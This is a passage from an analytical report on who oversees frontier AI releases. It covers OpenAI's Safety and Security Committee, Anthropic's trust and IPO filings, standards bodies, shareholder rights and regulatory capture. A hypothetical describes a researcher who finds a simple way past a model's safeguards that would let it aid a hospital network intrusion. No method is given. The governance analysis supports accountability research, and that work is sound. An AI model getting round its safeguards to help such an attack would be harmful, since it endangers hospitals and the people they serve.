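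The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to report publicly each year on progress towards its mission, which could fill some of these gaps. The first report was due around late October 2026, and OpenAI had not yet published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements in September 2026. The group asked for the SSC resolution, an account of each time the committee required safeguards or a delay, and specific figures for its staff and funding. It also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

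OpenAI may not have to provide any of this. The group describes the duty as demonstrating progress towards the mission. A report on medical research and cheaper access to ChatGPT might meet that duty without mentioning the committee.

### What Anthropic's listing revealed

For three years, the main document governing Anthropic's trust was private. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. As late as 7 October 2026, loops wrote that the trust agreement wasn't public and the trust didn't have to make public filings. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still described the trust as opaque.

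Anthropic filed the agreement four days later, with its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" as the last two of 33 exhibits. Anthropic had chosen not to publish the agreement since 2023, and released it when it wanted to sell shares to the public. OpenAI reportedly plans its own listing for 2027 or sooner, which might force similar disclosures.

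The most important news from the listing is how the trust can be dissolved. All seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights must agree, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If that is right, the 85% threshold in Anthropic's March 2025 charter no longer applies. The new rule gives each founder a veto over dissolving the trust, whereas four of the seven can direct the founders' share on ordinary matters.

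The trust is still vulnerable if the founders are united. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. thezvi reads the prospectus the same way. Unusually, employees lose their special voting shares if they join a competitor, according to Rijo, so a safety researcher who left for a rival in protest would no longer have a vote.

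The listing also cast doubt on the usual description that the trust chooses four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects only three. It nominates a fourth, who may hold the tie-breaking vote, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

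The fourth director matters because without that seat the trust and the other shareholders have three seats each. If the trustees thought the fourth director had sided with managers over a dangerous model, they would need the committee's permission to replace that person. HeadTopics mostly reposts other outlets' stories, and NPR gives the trust four seats without mentioning a condition. But thezvi calls one of the trust's seats "trickier", and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

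Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts in its filing, as securities rules allow for confidential information that the company considers immaterial. The missing details include the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether delaying a profitable model would put that money at risk, which the trustees and directors would presumably want to know before deciding.

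Outsiders also see little of the trustees' work. Anthropic announces new trustees, as it did with Ben Bernanke, but has not published what they advise or why they left a board seat empty for months.

The trustees contribute a short closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company plans to publish this report every year, which is more than Delaware requires. The report measures progress towards five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The goals are so broad that Anthropic has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as progress, and none is specifically about how well the trust or board oversees the company. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* similarly said that the governance structure in the prospectus leaves the company wide leeway in measuring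 its benefit to society.

### What a framework's score can establish

Outsiders can also read the safety frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Governance is one of the four equally weighted areas the criteria cover. Each score runs from 0% for a practice the framework doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores.

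Anthropic scored highest on governance with 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Microsoft scored 25%, NVIDIA 23%, Amazon 21%, Naver 18%, xAI 16%, Meta 15%, Google DeepMind 12%, Magic 10% and Cohere 7%. The median was 20%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most companies could promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

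This method works well for checking whether a company has made a promise. For example, none of the twelve companies commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and anyone can confirm that by reading the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also published the quotations and reasoning behind all their scores. That openness is especially valuable for G42's second place, because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework.

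Outsiders can learn much less from the scores about what companies do than about what their frameworks say. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, which explains part of its low score. Those bodies might be rigorous or barely exist. OpenAI scored 90% for board-level risk oversight because its framework lets the SSC review decisions and demand reports, and the board reverse decisions. The score doesn't show whether the committee heard about the suspicious activity before the Hugging Face attack.

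A score can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic tied for the highest score, 50%, on commitments to halt development, but the graders used the May 2025 version of its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Another problem is that some companies now have two frameworks. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its separate compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had a second framework, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, which Not For Private Gain calls a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says in the older document that it will work with third parties to test its models and safeguards, but in the newer one it says only that it "may" seek outside input. California can penalise OpenAI for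 breaking the newer document, so a company could earn a good grade for promises in one framework and face legal penalties only for breaking the weaker promises in the other.

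## Who can challenge a decision, and must anyone answer?

An outsider who learns of a bad decision may want to change it. Suppose a university researcher with early access to a new AI model finds a simple way around its safeguards, and the model will then help an amateur break into a hospital's network. The developer plans to release the model in three weeks. The researcher owns no shares in the company and has never worked there.

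She would probably write to the developer's safety team first, and the team may well fix the problem. But if it thanks her and keeps the release date, she needs someone who can overrule the team, or at least someone who has to answer her.

### Commenting on a draft standard

Anyone can comment on a draft European standard during its public enquiry, as the European Commission pointed out to the EU's ombudswoman. The researcher would send her comment to her national standards body, which decides what to pass on to JTC 21, the European AI committee. The committee's working group then has to consider the comment and normally records whether the group accepts it. The group owes that answer to the national body, so the researcher may never see it.

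She could also brief a group that already takes part. The European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and they could raise her point before a draft reaches the enquiry. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

Commenting on a standard is too slow a process for the researcher's case. EN 18286, the quality management standard, was open for comment for about twelve weeks. Someone who commented on the last day would have waited nearly five months for the final ballot to close, and nearly nine for the Commission to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The researcher's model would have been on sale for about eight months by then. The committee couldn't have delayed the model's release anyway, because it only writes rules about how companies test and manage their systems.

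### What a second vote adds

National standards bodies normally hold a Formal Vote after the enquiry, when they can see what the working group did with their comments. As it works through those comments, the group knows that a national body can vote against the standard if a serious objection is dismissed, and that enough votes against will stop it.

JTC 21's fast track removes that pressure when a draft skips the Formal Vote. Comments are then held for the next version, so the researcher could point out a mistake and the committee could still publish it. If the Commission cited the standard, companies could rely on the faulty text to show that they met the law. They might also have to change their procedures twice, since CMS told clients to expect early revisions of the fast-tracked standards.

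The Commission still checks each standard before citing it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail. But the Commission says it can't interfere in a standard's technical content if the text matches the law and the committee followed the proper procedure. Its review may catch the researcher's mistake, but it doesn't give her a right to an answer.

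### Appeals at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) gives objectors a much stronger claim to a reply. If the researcher were worried about an internet protocol that AI agents use, she could join the working group's mailing list the same day and object there.

If the group decided against her, she could take the matter to its chair and then to the area director who supervises it. From there she could appeal to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards, and then to the Internet Architecture Board, which can annul the steering group's decision but can't replace it. If she thought the IETF's rules were themselves unfair, she could then appeal to the board of the Internet Society, the nonprofit that hosts the IETF.

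A person appealing an IETF decision has two months to do so and must set out the facts in detail. The people hearing the appeal must review it and try to resolve it, but the IETF deliberately sets them no deadline because some disputes take longer than others.

The IETF gives an individual without an employer's backing more hearings than any of the other bodies do. But these hearings cover only the IETF's own standards and procedures, and an AI company can release its model while an appeal is under way.

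### Objecting after publication

Once the Commission has cited a European standard, an EU member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it doesn't meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. The researcher would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object on her behalf. A successful objection would affect the standard's legal standing, not her model's release.

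Courts can also interpret a harmonised standard. The EU's Court of Justice established this in 2016 in a case about a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built the centre with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the builder sued the supplier. The dispute raised questions about a harmonised standard for such stone, so in 2014 the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard. The Court of Justice ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law.

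The ruling means a company's own reading of EN 18286 isn't final. But James Elliott got that ruling because it could sue its supplier under a contract over a damaged building. The researcher has bought nothing from the AI developer, and the unreleased model hasn't harmed her.

The court also said that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. Corporate Europe Observatory relied on that duty in its complaint to the Ombudsman about secrecy at JTC 21, and the Commission had to answer a long list of questions in writing. The campaign group had received a quicker response when it sent questions directly to the Commission on 19 December 2024. It had a written reply on 8 January and met officials a week later. Neither approach would have forced an AI company to respond, since the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions.

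### Writing to the board

A board of directors can hold back a particular model. Delaware corporate law doesn't require directors to answer a stranger's letter, but they would be unwise to ignore one showing that the release would break a statute, because they have a duty to monitor whether the company obeys the law.

At OpenAI, the researcher should write to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can itself halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, could read her email on Monday and ask for a delay by Friday. That would be soon enough for her, but it depends entirely on the committee taking an interest. OpenAI's published agreement with California's attorney general gives her no right to a hearing, and she might never find out whether the committee discussed her evidence.

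### Buying a share

The researcher would gain some formal rights by becoming a shareholder. OpenAI is still private, but Anthropic's listing made this easy, since its shares were trading at around $99 on the first day, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

The best-known of these rights is the shareholder proposal. Under federal Rule 14a-8, a qualifying shareholder can require a listed company to include a proposal in the materials it sends to investors before a vote. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains that this saves the shareholder from preparing and distributing separate materials. The company usually prints its arguments against the proposal, so the shareholder gets a public answer.

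To qualify, she would need to hold $25,000 of stock for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. At $99 a share, $25,000 buys about 250 shares. If she had bought them on Anthropic's first day of trading, she could not have submitted a proposal before November 2027. Companies may also exclude proposals about their ordinary business, which could include a request to delay one model.

Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before, and only about 7% of those that reached a vote won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season*. The Standard reports that the founders' 50.1% of the vote at Anthropic covers shareholder proposals generally, so a proposal there would need their support to pass. Even if it passed, it would normally be only advice to the directors.

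This route may soon disappear. For decades, companies that wanted to exclude a proposal asked whether the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, would object. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and all of them in August 2026, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). Companies now decide for themselves, and shareholders who disagree have to sue.

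More shareholders are suing companies that exclude their proposals. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* counted five lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. In one, a New York City pension fund challenged AT&T for excluding a proposal on workforce diversity data, and the two sides settled. A pension fund can afford a lawsuit like this, though a university researcher probably can't.

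In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that it has no authority to intrude on state corporate law. Investors could then put proposals in a company's materials only if state law or the company's rules allowed it. Otherwise they would have to pay for their own campaign. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner says it thinks the SEC will probably go ahead, since Republican presidents appointed all its current members, but expects strong opposition and perhaps lawsuits.

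### Asking for the company's records

A shareholder with even one share in a Delaware company can also ask to inspect its records. Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. The shareholder must act in good faith, have a proper purpose such as investigating possible wrongdoing, describe that purpose in reasonable detail, and ask only for records specifically related to it. She can mostly see formal documents, including minutes of board and committee meetings and the papers directors received for their decisions, but emails are much harder to get.

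If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, she can go to court. This route is faster than anything the standards bodies offer, but the case could easily take longer than the three weeks left before the release. If she wins, the company can ask her to keep what she learns confidential. The papers might show that the directors had never heard of her finding, but the release would go ahead while she was still trying to get the papers.

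At OpenAI, shareholders' right to request company papers may not cover the most useful ones. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has no shareholders. A shareholder in the operating company could ask for that company's board papers, but probably not for the committee's minutes.

### Finding someone inside

The researcher's evidence may have more effect if an employee reports it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

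Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who made the report every month and inform their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A developer would therefore have to answer an employee who reported the researcher's finding, though possibly after the release.

These protections don't cover the researcher herself. They also don't cover an employee who tells her or a journalist that the danger is real, though other laws might.

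SB 53 gives a researcher one route of her own by requiring California's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. But the Act's definition of an incident mostly covers things that have already gone wrong, such as a death that results from a company losing control of a model. A warning about what an unreleased model could do would usually fall outside that definition. The office also doesn't have to tell the researcher what it did with her report.

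### Writing to the trustees

If the developer were Anthropic, the researcher could write to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees must consult the company on certain important matters, such as choosing new trustees, but neither Morley and colleagues nor Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes any duty to hear the public.

The trustees could still act on her letter by asking Anthropic for its test results, requesting an outside review of its risk report, or talking to the directors they elected. But a trustee could also ignore it, and she would have no grounds for complaint.

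If Anthropic needed the trust's approval because it was relying on the argument that its model adds little to existing risk, the researcher's evidence might persuade the trustees to refuse. Bilanz's description of the trust as able to block important decisions fits that situation, but the trustees cannot veto an ordinary release.

### The case for keeping challengers out

Anthropic designed the trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The same reasoning can be extended to complaints. If a body had to hear every challenge, it would hear most often from people with the money and motive to bring one, such as investors.

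Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News an example of this pressure. Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its directors' advisers thought it was worth. In Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

Shareholder proposals also show that people other than safety campaigners would use an open channel. About a fifth of the proposals that shareholders voted on in 2026 opposed environmental, social and governance policies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, though none passed. Shareholders can have influence without winning a vote. Mondaq reports the SEC's concern that the right to put a proposal in a company's materials gives them more bargaining power. If the trust had to investigate every warning before a release,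 a competitor could send one just to delay the launch.

These are good reasons not to let challengers overrule the trustees, but weaker reasons not to answer them. The trustees could acknowledge serious safety evidence and briefly explain what they did about it without having to obey whoever sent it. They could set a minimum standard of evidence to keep out most nuisance complaints.

The company and some large, long-term stockholders can enforce the trust's terms, so the trust isn't fully insulated from people with money at stake. The researcher can't enforce those terms and, unlike the company, has no right to be consulted. Protecting the trustees from investors doesn't explain why she should have less access than investors do.

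### A rule can wait, but a release may not

A researcher has more right to be heard about a sentence in a standard than about the release of a dangerous model. There are practical reasons for this. A standard applies to many companies for years, so the standards body can take months to collect comments, and it can publish a draft without revealing any one company's test results. A release depends on confidential evidence and a date that managers choose. If a warning delays the release, the company loses money even if the warning turns out to be wrong.

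But a right to comment on the rule won't help her contest the decision to release this model. Suppose JTC 21 accepts all her comments and the next edition of its risk management standard requires companies to test for her way round the safeguards. That could make later AI systems safer, but this model would already be on sale. To contest its release, she would need someone who had to consider her evidence before the release and could hold the model back while doing so. OpenAI's SSC can hold a model back but doesn't have to consider what she sends it, and the IETF, which does have to consider appeals, has no control over AI releases.

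Her best chance is probably to persuade a director or a member of the SSC privately. She could also publish her findings and hope that the embarrassment delays the release, but if the company went ahead anyway, she would have shown attackers how to get past the safeguards.

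## Who can capture each body, and how?

A researcher's best chance of stopping a dangerous release may be to speak privately with a director. The company's investors, customers and managers can also do this, as often as every week, and they capture the overseer if they steer it towards their own interests.

### Influence and capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. A firm can gain a lot from a rule that keeps out competitors, so it will spend money on lobbyists and campaign contributions. The rule's costs are spread across millions of customers, who each lose too little to organise against it. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, while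 farmers who used trucks wanted high ones. States whose farmers had more trucks tended to set higher limits.

Stigler's theory makes capture easy to allege, since almost any rule that companies like could count as evidence. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss propose a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Their test requires anyone alleging capture to explain what the public interest required and show that the rule shifted away from it towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

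In the same book, James Kwak describes a subtler kind of capture, "cultural capture", in which officials gradually adopt the outlook of people they meet and respect. It fits poorly with a definition of capture that requires intent, because nobody has to plan it. It may also be the most likely kind in a small group of trustees or directors who hear mostly from one company.

Capture can be hard to distinguish from expert advice. Suppose an engineer from an AI company tells a standards committee that a proposed test of hacking ability gives unreliable results, and the committee drops the test. If she is right, the committee has learned something useful. If the test works and her employer simply expected to fail it, the company has captured the committee on that point. The other members can tell the difference only if one of them knows enough to check. A conference paper, *Democratic Deficits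 in Global AI Governance*, accepts that governments can reasonably delegate technical work to experts, as they do with central banks, but objects to corporate dominance among those experts.

### Who sits on the European AI committee?

The best-known figures on who sits on JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). The campaign group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others described as members in posts or conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

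The sample left out at least a quarter of the registered experts, since the Commission knew of more than 200 in January 2025. The count also relies on what people write about themselves, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership. Consultants may be overrepresented, because they sell their expertise and so have more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on the committee, though the group saw no reason to suspect a bias.

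In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority, but a year later it cited the survey in which non-industry experts, including "independents", were more than half. Both could be true, depending on how consultants are counted. In CEO's own sample, 89 of the 143 people, or 62%, either worked in consulting or did not work directly for a company. A survey that counted consultants as independents could therefore find a non-industry majority among the same people where CEO found a corporate one.

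Consultants do not have to disclose publicly whom they represent. People involved in the process told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Participants at a JTC 21 meeting learn only a speaker's name and country. One anonymous expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

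Multinationals are allowed to join the national standards body in every country where they have a branch, and the membership fees hardly matter to them. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and one nonprofit's expert said it took nine months to get access to documents. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also describes a shortage of money and time among civil society groups and small firms in AI standards work worldwide.

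The imbalance is greater in the national committees, which decide how each country votes. Industry had 30 of the 52 listed members of the Dutch committee. Civil society made up about 4% of the French committee and had two of the 89 members of the British one. Even these lists may overstate the role of the smaller participants. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and five at most write the standards.

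The EU pays some groups to take part in setting standards. According to the European Commission, the consumer organisation ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, though that money covers standards on every subject. These groups can argue in meetings but cannot vote, though they still have some influence over the drafting. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management.

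The Commission also checks the draft standards. It has sometimes hired the consultancy EY to do this, and EY has people on JTC 21. For the AI Act, the Commission is using its own staff instead, which removes one possible conflict of interest. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives her decision of 25 November on the campaign group's complaint. She found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful, though she suggested ways to make the process more transparent. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether companies dominate the committee.

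### Two standards that went wrong

Microsoft's campaign for its document format, Office Open XML (OOXML), is the best-documented attempt to win a standards vote. An industry consortium submitted the format's specification, which ran to more than 6,000 pages, to ISO and IEC under their fast-track procedure. Microsoft had a lot of business at stake, because many governments wanted to store documents in standard formats and ISO had already approved a rival format.

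In Sweden, more than 20 companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted in August 2007. The committee backed the format. It then emerged that a Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support if they took part. Microsoft called the offer a mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

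The format narrowly failed in the international ballot that September. It won 17 of the 32 votes from participating members (53%), five short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were against it, just over the 25% limit. After a week-long meeting in Geneva to deal with the comments, countries could change their votes. Norway's standards body voted yes even though most of its technical committee was opposed. By the end of March 2008, support among participating members had risen to 24 of 32 votes (75%). Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success.

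By Carpenter and Moss's test, Microsoft's intent is clear, and its campaign plausibly changed the outcome. It is less clear whether the outcome harmed the public. Critics thought a second format would confuse buyers and protect Microsoft's dominance, while supporters pointed out that other companies could now read the specification for billions of existing documents. The OOXML case is therefore strong evidence that a company can fill a committee with allies, but weaker evidence of capture.

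Dual_EC_DRBG fits the definition better, although the suspected captor was a government agency. It is a method for generating random numbers, which software uses to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages they protect. NIST, the US standards institute, published it in 2006 as one of four recommended methods, after working on them with the National Security Agency (NSA).

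The method relies on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could have secretly known how they were related. Anyone who knew this could use a short sample of the generator's output to predict everything that followed. NIST kept the standard. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had become the standard's sole editor. NIST then advised people to stop using the method, and removed it from its recommendations the following year.

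An expert panel that reviewed the affair in 2014 urged NIST to employ more cryptographers of its own, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST had the same problem as in the example of the engineer and the hacking test, because it had sought help from the most expert organisation available, the NSA, which also had a reason to want a weak standard. Shumow and Ferguson found the flaw because the text was public and they knew enough to check it, but NIST did not act on it until six years later, after a leak.

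### When a minority can say no

Defenders of standards bodies can reply that consensus protects against capture, because even a company that fills half the seats has to deal with sustained opposition from any important interest. One good example comes from JTC 21. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, as its quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also the European editor for the item.

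Other experts objected that the standard dealt with an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. They also disliked ISO's definition of risk. An expert who worked on both committees said it would have let firms weigh people's rights against profit. The committee went through the text line by line, departed from it where necessary, and produced EN 18286.

If this was an attempt at capture, it failed, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, though there is no proof. Still, a company that dislikes a rule can benefit from blocking it as well as from writing it, and the lack of standards helped postpone the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

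Timothy Simcoe (2012) measured this effect at the IETF in *Standard Setting Committees*. He studied the years from 1993 to 2003, when the internet became commercial and the IETF's standards took longer to finish. He estimated the share of participants in each working group who came from companies, partly from their email addresses, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Groups with a higher ratio took longer to agree on standards. The same pattern did not appear in the IETF's other documents, which are not standards and need less agreement. This suggests that the delay came from companies fighting over who would benefit, since harder technical problems should have slowed both kinds of document.

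Simcoe's study partly supports the defence, because companies with conflicting interests do obstruct one another, which makes it hard for any one of them to take over. But the companies may all agree that a safety standard should be weak. Outsiders then have to object, and they have the least money and time. The consensus rule also lets companies veto a strict standard.

### OpenAI's directors and their other interests

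Not For Private Gain counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among six of the foundation's ten directors in September 2026:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has investments in companies that supply or work with OpenAI.
- Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
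- David Vélez and Robin Vince run Nubank and BNY, which are also customers.

Paul Christiano's appointment then brought the board to eleven members. Six votes are a majority, so the directors with these ties could pass a decision without any other votes.

Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, but these ties are easy to check. OpenAI itself features Nubank and BNY on its website. The implications of these ties are less certain. Vince's bank might want early access to a powerful model, but it would also suffer if criminals used the model to break into its network. Ogunlesi more clearly stands to gain from expansion, because data centres earn more when AI companies grow. None of this proves that a director has put another business ahead of OpenAI's mission.

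Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also serve on the company's board and must switch between two sets of duties. The agreements with the attorneys general require them to take annual training on how to do that. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers deliver the training. It is not publicly known whether the foundation's board has its own lawyer.

The foundation has its own financial interest, a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion by Not For Private Gain's estimate. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times the minimum it planned to give away in the year from March 2026. A director could sincerely regard that as money for future medical research. Under the charter, the company's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but this stockholder is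 a charity with the same mission as the company.

Investors can apply pressure without a vote. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and reportedly plans a stock market listing. Directors know that a long delay could make it harder to raise the next round of funding, and they saw in 2023 how quickly employees and a large partner can turn against a board that dismisses its chief executive.

### What would tempt a trustee?

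According to Anthropic, its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust's share pays them nothing if profits rise, so a trustee who approves of a costly delay loses no money on shares. This protects them better than anything at OpenAI or JTC 21 does from the kind of capture Stigler described.

Anthropic's trustees can gain from the company in ways that a ban on owning shares doesn't prevent. They are well paid, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust for a senior job at the company within eight months of becoming a trustee. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his decisions, but a trustee who hoped for one would have a reason not to annoy the managers. A waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would weaken that incentive.

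Anthropic also influenced the trust from the start, because its board chose the first five trustees. Only one of them is left, so that selection matters less now. But trustees choose their own successors, and people tend to choose colleagues who think as they do. The company can also argue against candidates before the trustees decide. Trustees get most of their information about Anthropic from the company itself, and these conditions are enough for what Kwak calls cultural capture.

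A captured trust could be hard to repair because its trustees choose their own successors. A majority that had adopted the managers' views could decline to renew a dissenter's one-year term and pick a more agreeable replacement. OpenAI's foundation has a similar weakness if its directors still choose their own successors, though the attorneys general at least meet its leaders regularly.

A government could also capture the trust. Several trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, have close links to Washington. These links might help the trustees understand military risks, or make them reluctant to support the company if it refused to work with the armed forces. There is no public evidence that any official has pressured a trustee, but a government can also pressure the company directly. In February 2026, according to a Fortune headline that Not For Private Gain cites,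 President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's contracts, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours later.

### How many people would it take?

These channels of influence are hard to measure, but votes can be counted, so the table shows the smallest number of voters who could together produce each outcome.

| Body | Outcome | Smallest number needed |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Adopt a standard for the AI Act | 16 of 29 national bodies, with 65% of the population |
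| JTC 21 | Block a standard | 3 national bodies, if they include Germany and France |
| OpenAI Foundation | Replace the company's directors | 6 of 11 directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Halt a release | 3 of 5 members |
| Anthropic's trust | Choose the trust's directors | 3 trustees |
| Anthropic's founders | Choose the other directors | 4 of 7 founders |

The European figures come from the voting rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026). They are based on the assumption that every country votes and that CEN's version of the rules applies, since EN 18286 is in CEN's catalogue. A standard needs support from at least 55% of the national bodies that vote, and the supporters' countries must have at least 65% of the combined population of the voting countries. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, votes on standards the Commission has requested are counted twice, first for all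 34 members and then for only the 29 from the EU, Norway and Iceland. If the results differ, the second count decides. The British and Turkish bodies can vote on these standards, but they can't get one adopted if the 29 reject it.

Germany and France have a third of the population of those 29 countries. With one more country, even one as small as Austria, they could take the opposition above 35% of the population and block a standard. The 14 smallest countries could also block one, with less than a tenth of the population, because the other 15 would fall short of 55% of the votes. Under CENELEC's version, 15 national bodies could adopt a standard and it would take at least four to block one.

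Countries often vote on a draft twice, at the public enquiry and in the Formal Vote. A company that loses the first vote can try again in the second, and so can opponents of a draft that passed. If the enquiry vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes, it may already skip the Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes a plan to make direct publication the normal next step after a successful enquiry, which would usually leave opponents only one chance to stop a draft.

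Each of the sixteen national bodies has its own committee. Suppose twenty people are active in each committee and a simple majority decides its position. Winning over eleven people in each of the sixteen countries would take 176 people, while blocking a standard would take 33. These numbers are only illustrative, because national committees look for consensus and a multinational may already employ some of the people it needs. Influencing the few people who write a clause is also much easier than defeating it in a vote.

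The OpenAI and Anthropic figures assume that a simple majority of all members decides. Under Delaware's default rules, six of the foundation's eleven directors could hold a meeting, and four of those six could approve a decision, though the foundation's bylaws may require more. The SSC's figure also assumes that its four earlier members have stayed and Christiano is the fifth.

Vacancies make Anthropic's trust easier to capture. A majority takes three votes when the trust has four or five members, but only two when it has three, as it did between August and October 2026. A majority of trustees still can't decide everything, since the trust reportedly needs a committee's consent to fill its fourth board seat, and the directors they choose can vote as they like. Dissolving the trust would require the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders.

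The figure of four founders is probably less useful than it looks, because the seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since, according to The Straits Times. Someone who persuaded Dario Amodei might not need to win over three others separately.

Managers who want to release a risky model usually need even fewer allies, because the overseers only have to do nothing. With four trustees in office, two can block the majority needed to replace a director. On the SSC, three members can let the model through by declining to order a halt. In either case, an outside group that wants to stop the model has to win over a majority.

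One advantage of small bodies whose members are publicly known is that journalists can find out who else pays each trustee or director and notice when one takes a job at the company.

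## What happens when a rule or promise is broken?

A journalist can expose a director's conflict of interest but can't penalise the company or force it to change course. That requires someone with standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) and a court or agency with the power to impose a remedy.

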